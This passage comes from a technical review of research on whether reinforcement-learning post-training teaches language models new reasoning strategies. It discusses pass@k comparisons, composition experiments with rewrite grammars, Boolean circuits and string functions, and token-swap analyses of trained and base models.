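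The four-question lead consists of five gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the result needs repeating on a larger set. The mechanism Zhai and colleagues propose is also reweighting, in which the trained agent favours existing search strategies that more often lead to a correct answer. Their formal definition of expansion requires a problem that the starting model could not solve with unlimited attempts. Hardly any problem would qualify, because the starting model gives almost every text some positive probability. The experiment is better understood as a test of what training makes practical within 64 attempts.

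Training on one kind of problem and testing on another can also show whether general habits improve. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took a version of Olmo 3 that its developers had fine-tuned for conversation and trained it only on logic puzzles. On a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, pass@32 rose from 16% to 23% after the model imitated a teacher's puzzle solutions, then to 29% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made chains of calculation and checking longer, but cut backtracking by about 80% and tentative hypotheses by about 70%.

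The researchers then added a bonus for correct rollouts that the model would rarely have written before reinforcement learning. This restored much of the backtracking and raised pass@32 to 36%. The bonus targets the weakness in the reweighting argument, since it gives extra weight to the rare successes that ordinary training tends to lose. But 32 attempts are few by the standards of this dispute, and the comparison with the base model could look different at 1,000.

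### What pass@k cannot show

A correct answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and is almost certain to be right at least once in 8,192. Models do not guess evenly over that range, but lucky guesses still make results at very large values of *k* hard to interpret on this exam.

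To test whether lucky guesses explained why the curves crossed, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without reasoning. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems. They also read the successful responses to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

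Even a careful reading of a base model's responses can give the model too much credit. The study presents as correct one response to a problem about 900 residents who own various items. The response adds four groups to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the response reaches the right answer, 73. The model had a valid method, since its equation is sound, but the response would have counted as a failure if it had contained only one of the errors.

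The token limit, prompts and answer checker also affect the result. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per response and Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768, and a model that reasons at length is at a disadvantage under the shorter limit. On Reasoning Gym, Wu and colleagues had to rewrite the prompts and accept more answer formats because the original checker often could not parse the starting model's answers. Without those changes, some of ProRL's apparent gains would have come from better formatting.

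A test's sampling settings may rule out a response that the model could produce in training, because the response needs an unlikely token. Both studies tested models at a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Yue and colleagues ran their own training at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often.

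The main limitation of pass@k for identifying new strategies is that it counts correct answers regardless of the method used. A trained model may have found a new method for a problem its base model could already solve, or it may solve a new problem by making fewer mistakes with an old method.

Zhai and colleagues came closer to measuring strategies by comparing sequences of search queries. About 84% of the trained agent's sequences did not appear in any of the starting model's 64 attempts at the same question. But the starting model produced about 40 different sequences in those 64 attempts, so a second batch from it would also contain many new ones. The 84% figure would be evidence of a new strategy only if it were clearly higher than the share of new sequences in that second batch, and if the agent's new sequences differed in approach and not just wording.

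## Controlled experiments on building new procedures from known steps

Some researchers write the training data themselves, because nobody can search everything that a commercial language model was trained on. They invent a small formal language or a type of puzzle, train a model on it and keep every example, so they can check whether any demonstrated a given strategy. They can also use an ordinary program to classify each step in the model's output, which is more dependable than counting words or using another model as a judge.

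Most of these experiments study composition, in which a model combines steps it already knows into a procedure it did not carry out before. The researchers want to know whether an outcome reward can produce this, and what the model has to learn first.

### The rewrite grammar

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (posted in July 2026 and revised in November), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe studied composition using an artificial language of 20 letters that they call a rewrite grammar. Each letter has one to three rules for replacing it with a string of two to six letters. In one version of the language, q can become imr and j can become gd. Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction. No two rules share a string, so imr can contract only to q.

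The researchers pretrained a small model, with about 40 million parameters, on random chains of expansions and contractions. Each line gave the current word, one rule, the place where it applied, and the resulting word. Because the chains had no goal, the model learned the rules from them without being shown how to solve anything.

For reinforcement learning, they gave the model a long word and a target letter, and the model had to contract the word to that letter. One of their examples starts from bbimrgdg and has the target b. Applying one rule at a time takes four contractions:

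bbimrgdg → bbqgdg → bbqjg → sqjg → b

A program sorted the model's contractions into four kinds. The first applies one rule per line, and the second, a macro, combines rules in a single line. For example, if the rules contract ba to d and de to a, the first kind takes two lines to turn bae into de and then a, while a macro goes directly from bae to a.

| Kind of contraction | What one line does | Example |
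|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule | bae → de |
| Macro | Skips the intermediate words in a sequence of contractions | bae → a |
| Parallel | Makes separate contractions in different parts of the word | bbimrgdg → bbqjg |
| Spurious | Makes a change that the rules do not allow | bae → k |

The program that generated the pretraining chains could produce only primitive steps, so the model's pretraining data contained no macros or parallel contractions.

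### Problems too long to solve one step at a time

The model could write at most 256 tokens per attempt. Because each line repeats the whole word, long words use up this limit quickly. A solution made of primitive steps fit within the limit only at the easiest of five levels, so at every higher level the model had to do more on each line.

The reward was 1 if the output had the right format, each line continued from the one before, and the last word was the target letter. Otherwise it was 0. The checker did not test whether the rules allowed each contraction, so a model could in principle earn the reward using one they did not allow.

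On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. The test had only 16 problems per level, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but more than 16,000 failed attempts at each level are good evidence that the pretrained model almost never used the necessary shortcuts.

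The pretrained model scored zero because it lacked a procedure for solving these problems within 256 tokens, which reinforcement learning added. It might already have had the knowledge to solve many of them one rule at a time if it had been free to write more. Unlike in most pass@k comparisons, the rule-by-rule method could not have produced the successes, and the researchers could inspect every line for cheating.

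### Single steps first, then macros

The model first became more reliable at primitive contractions. Its use of macros began to increase near iteration 5,000 and overtook its use of primitive steps near iteration 12,500. After that, it reused a stable set of macros and parallel contractions. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this chunking, a term from psychology that describes, for example, how chess experts learn to see familiar arrangements of pieces as single units.

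A model might not learn macros until it can perform primitive steps reliably, because a macro earns a reward only if the rest of the attempt is also correct. Suppose a solution needs one macro and eight primitive steps. If the model gets each primitive step right 80% of the time, it completes all eight in only 17% of attempts, so most attempts containing the macro fail. At 98% per step, it completes all eight in 85% of attempts, so a useful macro usually leads to a reward.

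The researchers also trained the same pretrained model with rejection fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model improved early but then levelled off, although it experimented with plenty of contractions that skipped steps. Most of these were spurious. The model trained with GRPO wrote fewer spurious contractions, and a growing share of its shortcuts were valid.

### How failed attempts improve the selection

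The difference may come from the failed attempts, which GRPO uses and rejection fine-tuning throws away. Suppose the model writes *G* rollouts for a problem and *n* of them succeed. A feature, such as a particular macro, appears in *a* of the successes and *b* of the failures. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, so the advantages are

each success: √((G − n)/n)

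each failure: −√(n/(G − n))

Adding up the advantages of all the rollouts that contain the feature gives the total push on it:

a√((G − n)/n) − b√(n/(G − n)) = [a(G − n) − bn] / √(n(G − n))

The denominator is positive and the same for every feature in the group, so the sign of a(G − n) − bn determines whether GRPO makes a feature more or less likely. The sign is positive when the feature is more common among successes than failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues write the same result as a difference between two rates, a/n − b/(G − n), multiplied by √(n(G − n)).

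Take a group of 16 rollouts with 4 successes:

| Feature | Successes containing it | Failures containing it | a(G − n) − bn | Effect of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid macro | 3 of 4 | 2 of 12 | 36 − 8 = +28 | More likely |
| Spurious contraction | 2 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 24 − 36 = −12 | Less likely |

Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the four successful rollouts. Two of them contain the spurious contraction, so the model learns to copy it along with the rest of those rollouts.

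Rejection fine-tuning can also make a bad feature less common. The spurious contraction appears in 11 of the 16 rollouts (69%) but in only 50% of the successes, so a model that matched its successes exactly would use it less often. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning on the model's current rollouts changes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. They attribute the gap between the two methods in practice to repeated copying of small batches, in which some bad habits happen to accompany success and there are no failures to count against them.

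The derivation leaves out the cap on updates, the drift penalty and differences between tokens. It also doesn't explain why the model avoided spurious jumps straight to the target letter. Such a jump would have earned the reward every time, so comparing successes with failures would have favoured it. The pretrained model may rarely have produced these jumps, or the drift penalty may have discouraged them.

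Other researchers have found a similar advantage for GRPO. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) fixed its predictions and success criterion before any training, then compared the two methods on an artificial counting task with the same prompts and checker. GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher on a selected set of prompts. Three rounds of rejection fine-tuning, each using new rollouts, recovered only 3.2 of those points. The study used one family of tasks and one base model, and it did not isolate the effect of learning from failures.

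### What the model needs from pretraining

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data to see what reinforcement learning was building on. They used a weight, ρ, to make contractions more likely whenever the current word allowed one. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all with the same basic weight, the contraction has a 1 in 4 chance of being next when ρ is 1, and a 4/(3 + 4), or 57%, chance when ρ is 4.

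Raising ρ makes contractions more common and more likely to occur in unbroken runs. To separate these effects, the researchers created another set of chains with about the same share of contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer runs.

Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions. With a higher ρ, these shortcuts appeared earlier and more often. The model pretrained on the matched chains behaved much like the one at ρ = 1, even though it was trained on about as many contractions as the model at ρ = 2. The shortcuts therefore depended on training with contractions in sequence.

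A macro is a sequence of contractions with the intermediate steps left out. A model pretrained on such sequences had therefore seen the macro's parts in the right order, but never the shortcut itself. The result falls between the two usual accounts of reasoning training. Reward did more than make a complete strategy more frequent, but it could not build the strategy from isolated rules.

### The same test in a larger model

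In the grammar, a macro is always the same string of letters, so the model could have memorised a list of useful replacements. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on Qwen3-4B, in which the variable names changed from problem to problem. The task was to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values with operations such as "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "exclusive or" (⊕). An exclusive or is true only when its two inputs differ, so Y ⊕ Y is always false.

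In a circuit with two parts, g₁ = B ⊕ B and g₂ = A ⊕ g₁, a model working one step at a time first finds that g₁ is false and then that g₂ equals A, while a macro goes directly to A. The researchers replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model on examples that explained these tokens and eliminated one part of a circuit at a time. They then applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

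Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. All 57 solutions contained at least one valid macro and no invalid steps.

The researchers then looked at how the model used four particular macros, none of which the fine-tuning examples had shown:

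| Macro | Needed for problems during GRPO? | Circuits on which the model applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three, the expression in brackets is always true or always false, and removing it leaves X. The model was trained on two forms of this idea and applied it to a third, which rules out simple memorisation of strings. Nine circuits are too few to measure how reliably it did this, because 7 successes out of 9 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 97%.

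The model never used the last macro, absorption, which works differently because neither part of the expression is constant. Absorption is a standard law of Boolean algebra, so Qwen3-4B had almost certainly read about it in pretraining, but that was evidently not enough for the model to apply it to the disguised operations. Reading about the other three macros was presumably not enough either, which makes it more likely that GRPO built them. However, the researchers did not control Qwen's pretraining data as they had controlled the grammar, and once the model had learned what the tokens meant, it could have drawn on ordinary Boolean algebra.

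### Combining functions on strings

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested composition with 25 functions that transform text. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another adds a reversed copy, turning "tihes" into "tihessehit". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess from the names what they did.

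The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. They showed it each function's definition, collected its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed. In the second stage, the model saw the functions' names but not their definitions. It had to work out the result of a single function or of one function applied to the output of another, and the reward depended only on the final text. The tests used functions that were not used in the second stage.

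| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs thus improved accuracy on chains of three, which did not appear in the second stage. Accuracy on chains of four also rose, from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model about 90% accurate on them but hardly helped it combine them.

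With more attempts per problem, the trained model's lead over the starting model disappeared on easy problems and grew on hard ones. On chains of five functions, the lead was 4 percentage points with one attempt and about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues found no such growth in mathematics because the base models in that study could already solve most of the problems, so training provided little incentive to learn a new skill.

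Before training on pairs of functions, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its responses on chains of three, often by analysing one function and stopping. After the training it no longer did this, and its most common error was a mistake within a single function.

The skill also helped on a different task. The researchers taught a model the basics of both the string functions and Countdown, the number game, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string problems. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% after training that included pairs of functions, compared with about 20% after training on single functions. A model that had practised combining string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. A general habit of working step by step could explain this transfer.

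It is less clear that composition was new to Llama. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that a large pretrained model may already have learned to compose, in which case reinforcement learning only strengthened the ability. Llama's training data surely included a lot of code in which one function calls another. The first stage might also have suppressed the ability, since each of its more than 100,000 training responses dealt with one function. A model that stops after one function might be following that pattern. Testing Llama on pairs before the first stage, with the definitions in the prompt, would show whether it could already compose.

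In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked for new combinations within Countdown. They removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with the longer solutions built from it, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the rest. The model still learned to use the missing forms. The base model could write expressions of these forms, but rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. So the model mostly learned to recognise when a combination would work.

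Some combinations were much harder than others. The trained model was right 88% of the time when its answer divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. The solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 is an example of the second kind. A model working from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before the expression that makes it a good choice. Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck. The gap was smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 91% on the first kind and 80% on the second.

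### When composition fails to appear

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. Its experiments used arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around after 10 and have scrambled labels. In some problems, a model had to find the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result. It could work forwards through the operations or backwards by undoing them, and the researchers controlled which method it learned by fine-tuning it on one or both.

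| Method shown in fine-tuning | Accuracy on longer problems before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods quickly learned which one suited each kind of problem. The forward-only model never discovered how to work backwards. Its accuracy on problems that asked for the starting number was 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after.

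The researchers then joined several problems into a chain, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of three to five problems if the fine-tuning data included chains of two, but it did not help if the data included only separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this finding is in tension with the results on string functions.

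The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, so GRPO had successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three. A model that has never joined two problems will seldom solve a chain of three by chance, so most of these problems probably fell in GRPO's dead zone. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also stopped training after 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas macros in the rewrite grammar began increasing only after about 5,000 iterations. Step counts are not directly comparable between experiments, and Yuan and colleagues saw composition within several hundred steps, so the short run is probably not the whole explanation.

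*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in a simplified Transformer that starts with only a one-step skill, an outcome reward can teach procedures of several steps, but only up to a critical length, beyond which the reward is too rare to guide learning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found in an experiment with chains of length five that including simpler examples in training made a model more accurate on the hardest ones.

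Rewarding partial success can also get training started. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles adapted from a 2010 computer game in which a machine sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts, and ordinary GRPO training didn't help. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed, and after this warm-up rewarded only complete success. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then improved suddenly to nearly 100%.

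The model could not have seen the language before, but the reasoning was more familiar, because the puzzles resemble the construction of finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science. The warm-up also gave the model more information than an outcome reward does, since the model could learn from a program that passed half the tests. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can get from no observed successes to near-perfect performance, but only with help that is not available for many mathematics problems. In separate tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, skills learned one at a time transferred to some problems that combined them, but not to problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

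It is easier to settle whether the model has to learn the individual steps first. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, invented biographies and asked questions that needed both a memorised fact and a fact given in the prompt. A model fine-tuned directly on such questions scored 90% when they connected facts in ways it had practised, but 18% when they connected facts in new ways. Reinforcement learning then added almost nothing. The model did much better on the new connections when the researchers first taught it the two skills separately (using memorised facts and using facts from the prompt), then applied reinforcement learning on combined questions.

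However, practising individual steps does not replace practising their combination. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied GRPO either to single operations on lists, trees and other data structures or to sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on these mixed sequences and kept the model about as good at single operations. The pattern held in models from three families. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise found that training on isolated skills did not teach a model to recombine them in longer problems.

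### How pretraining, mid-training and reward divide the work

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all three training stages at once. They trained models with 100 million parameters on invented arithmetic word problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations needed to solve it. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

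Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO using problems from one of four difficulty ranges and measured whether the models solved more problems in 128 attempts.

| Test problems | Base model in 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solved nearly all | No improvement, whatever the training range |
| 11–14 operations | Solved some | Improved after training on 11–14 |
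| 15–20 operations | Solved almost none | Improved after training on 11–14 |

The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training was less effective on problems that were too easy or too hard. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the edge of competence, where the model usually fails on a single attempt but succeeds in some of many attempts. They suggest selecting training problems from this range and updating the selection as the model improves.

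This supports Yuan and colleagues' explanation of the disagreement about pass@k. It also fits the rewrite grammar results, where the pretrained model never solved the hardest problems but could learn macros gradually from the easier levels.

In another experiment, the researchers used problems that required the same reasoning in two settings, such as a zoo and a school, and varied how much the model read about the second setting in pretraining. Pretraining included only the simplest problems from that setting. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to the second setting. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. On the harder problems, the trained models also produced correct solutions whose structure differed more from those they had seen in the first setting.

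One per cent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million tokens of simple examples. Few strategies take up that large a share of a commercial model's training text, but a larger model may need a smaller share because it can relate a new topic to many others. The experiment shows that some exposure is necessary, but it does not establish how much other models need.

The researchers then divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to write its own attempts. By their estimate, one problem with six rollouts of 2,048 tokens takes as much as mid-training on 20,480 tokens. Using some of the computation for mid-training on problems at the edge of the model's competence raised performance on the hardest problems by 10.8% compared with reinforcement learning alone. Giving most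 of the computation to mid-training worked best for problems slightly beyond the original range, while giving most of it to reinforcement learning worked best for problems well beyond it.

Mid-training included worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, so it demonstrated procedures that the model would otherwise have had to build during reinforcement learning. Developers have good reason to combine mid-training with reinforcement learning, because the combination works better. But the more worked reasoning they add to mid-training, the harder it becomes to tell which strategies the model learned from reward.

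### What carries over to large models

The rewrite-grammar experiment is a well-documented case of an outcome reward producing a strategy that no training example contained, which is enough to refute the claim that this can't happen. It doesn't show how often this happens in large models, and the artificial tasks differ from ordinary reasoning training in ways that could make combining known steps easier or harder.

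The artificial tasks use a short list of steps. With 25 string functions there are 625 ordered pairs, and a model can try a sizable fraction of them during training. Mathematics has no such short list of methods. If there were 10,000 methods, there would be 100 million ordered pairs, most of them useless. Pretraining has taught a large model which methods tend to go together, so it does not choose among these pairs at random. This makes a good combination easier to find, but also makes it more likely that somebody has already written it down.

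The token limit is another difference. The rewrite-grammar and Boolean-circuit experiments both penalised long solutions so severely that the model had to find shortcuts. Developers of reasoning models generally allow thousands of tokens, so a model can work one step at a time and still earn the reward. The pressure to merge steps should therefore be weaker, but it does not disappear, because every model has some limit and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

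*Composition-RL* (2026) provides some direct evidence from more realistic tasks. It joined existing problems into pairs, so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second, and trained models on these pairs with reinforcement learning. It then tested the models on chains of three problems.

| Model size | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
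| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice with pairs helped at every size, as it had with string functions. But all four models could already solve many chains of three without it, so the training made an existing ability more reliable. In tests of tool use, He and colleagues also found preliminary signs that training on combined tasks transfers to their parts better than training on the parts transfers to the combined tasks.

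Neither study shows a large model inventing a procedure that was missing from its training text. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may not capture natural reasoning, where the boundaries between skills are less clear. Olmo 3 would be a good place to look for a natural case because its data and checkpoints are open. Researchers could find a shortcut that becomes common during its reinforcement learning and check whether it already appears in the training text or the base model's samples. They could then remove the text that teaches one of the component steps, repeat the training, and see whether the shortcut still appears.

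## What changes inside a response, and whether the written reasoning shows it

The rewrite grammar had only a few kinds of step, so a program could classify every line. Ordinary mathematical reasoning has no short list of step types, but researchers can still compare a trained model with its base model by giving both the same text and comparing their predictions for each next token. They can then swap some of one model's tokens into the other's response and see whether the answer changes. In these experiments, the two models agree at most positions, and a small share of the token choices accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

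### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base and tested both models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.00% to 19.32%. It also changed how the responses looked. The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", wrote about twice as much, and used "wait" 5.7 times per response instead of 0.3. (Kou and colleagues' one exception, in which zero-RL introduced the word, also started from a Qwen3-4B model.)

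To find out which changes mattered, the researchers had the two models write responses together. At each step, both models predicted the next token from the problem and the text so far. If both ranked the same token first, the researchers sampled the next token from the base model; otherwise, they used the trained model's top choice.

The researchers measured how much of the training gain each intervention recovered:

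recovery = (accuracy with the intervention − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

The joint responses were correct 18.44% of the time, which recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

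Four per cent is still about 250 tokens per response, and the base model continues from text that includes them. The joint responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and far above the base model's 3,248. The trained model's tokens therefore changed much of what the base model wrote after them.

### The opening word and the later choices

Every joint response began with "Alright", so the researchers tested that word separately. They also tried several ways to improve the base model without using the trained model's later choices.

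| How the response was written | Accuracy, one attempt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | Below 0% |

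A single word at the start recovered about a third of the gain, perhaps because it made the base model continue in the style of someone working through a problem. The later choices added another 5.2 percentage points. According to the third row, only 1.5 of those points came from using a top choice instead of a random sample.

One rule inserted "Wait" when the base model was about to start a new section after a formula, a place where the trained model often paused. This cut the base model's accuracy by more than half. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model used the word nearly as often on average, so the number of pauses was not the problem. Neither rule used what the model had just derived, although a better rule might.

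The researchers also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the base model's distribution. They used power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power and rescales, so that likely responses become even more likely. With the power of 4 used here, a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2025 exam rose from 9.58% to 13.75%, but choosing the most likely token at every step gave 13.33%. On the exams from 2022 to 2024, its accuracy stayed at 10.00%.

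Sharpening favours the responses the base model is likely to write, whether or not they are correct, and on hard problems most of them are wrong. Reward can instead favour an unlikely response that reaches the right answer. The test used only one power and one length limit, and power sampling raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Power sampling's failure may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of using it to sample long responses.

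### An overlap check that began with one word

One AIME problem from 2025 asks how many pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y*, each from −100 to 100, satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left-hand side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). Setting the first factor to zero gives 67 pairs and setting the second to zero gives 51, for a total of 118. But the pair (0, 0) is in both groups, so the answer is 117. The base model could factor the equation, but in 16 attempts it never checked for the overlap or reached the right answer. The joint method was correct in 10 of 16 attempts.

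When one of the joint responses had just reached 118, the base model's top choice was to start a new section, whereas the trained model's was "Wait". After "Wait" was added, the models checked whether the two cases overlapped, found the shared pair and subtracted 1. The base model wrote most of this check, so it could evidently carry it out once the check had begun.

The word "Wait" doesn't always lead to a useful check. In a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, a joint response assumed that the diagonals ran along the axes. After the trained model's "Wait", the response correctly questioned this assumption but kept it anyway, and gave 959 instead of the correct 480.

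Such pauses were a small part of what the trained model contributed. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct joint responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and only 2.6% were opening words, pauses or the prefix "Re". Some of the wording changes may matter for reasons a reader can't see, though others probably make no difference.

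### Whether a few decisions can make a new strategy

The trained model usually makes choices that the base model already ranked highly. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where training had substantially changed the predictions of Qwen2.5-32B. At these positions, over 80% or over 90% of the trained model's top choices, depending on the training method, were already among the base model's top three. The researchers conclude that training redirects the model towards routes it could already take.

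They also ran the swap in reverse. One trained version scored about 25% on AIME 2024, compared with 8% for the base model. Replacing an average of 29 tokens per response with the base model's choices lowered the trained version's score to 8%. A more strongly trained version scored about 45% and fell to the same level after 173 replacements. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, so the trained models depended on choices that a reader might consider interchangeable.

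However, a combination of ordinary choices can be rare. If a solution depends on ten choices and the base model makes each one correctly 30% of the time, it gets all ten right in about six attempts in a million, even though no single token is surprising.

For many AIME problems, the necessary combination was not very rare. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of the problems and their trained model 61.4%, a convergence like the one Yue and colleagues reported. The joint method solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model. It kept more of the base model's variety while using choices from the trained model that usually helped. But it ran both models at every step, and the researchers caution that its success doesn't show that training created routes to a solution that the base model lacked.

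The small number of borrowed tokens also doesn't show that the base model already had the skill. The trained model reads the whole response so far before choosing each token, so a borrowed token can carry the result of a calculation that the base model couldn't do. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model choose about 8% of the tokens in responses by a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. The small model recovered most of the larger one's reasoning performance and beat a reasoning model of its own size. It presumably lacked some of the larger model's abilities, so at least some of the skill came from the borrowed tokens.

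The overlap check is easier to interpret, because the trained model initiated the pause and the base model wrote most of the check. A model that reliably checks for double counting whenever it adds up two cases has a reusable strategy. Whether training created that strategy or elicited it depends on how often the base model would make the check by itself. The base model did not make it in sixteen attempts, which is compatible with a rate as high as 17%.

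### Learning when to use a skill

A better test would hint to the base model what kind of step to take without supplying the words. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues came close to this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few recurring patterns. For each trained model, it sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 categories by their role.

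For each category, the researchers then found a direction in the base model's internal state that pushed the model towards that kind of step. When the base and trained models disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the trained model's internal state to choose a category. They added that category's direction to the base model's internal state, but the base model still chose the token.

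Steering 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the gain in four models trained with zero-RL. In four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, steering recovered only 11%. Choosing the category at random in two of the zero-RL models reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so when each kind of step occurred mattered. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas imitation also gives it new ones.

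Recovery was lower on harder problems than the average suggests. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter zero-RL models, the method recovered 49% to 60% of the gain on two sets of competition problems. The rest of the gain could come from new skills, or from old ones that a single direction can't represent. The researchers also fitted the directions to the trained model's next tokens, so the directions may have carried some of that model's knowledge. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation may reflect the limits of the method.

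Learning when to use a skill is a substantial change. A student may know how to check an answer by substituting it back into the equation, but almost never think to do it. If training makes that step reliable, it has produced a better procedure, although by the strictest standard the skill is not new.

### The 29 newly solved problems

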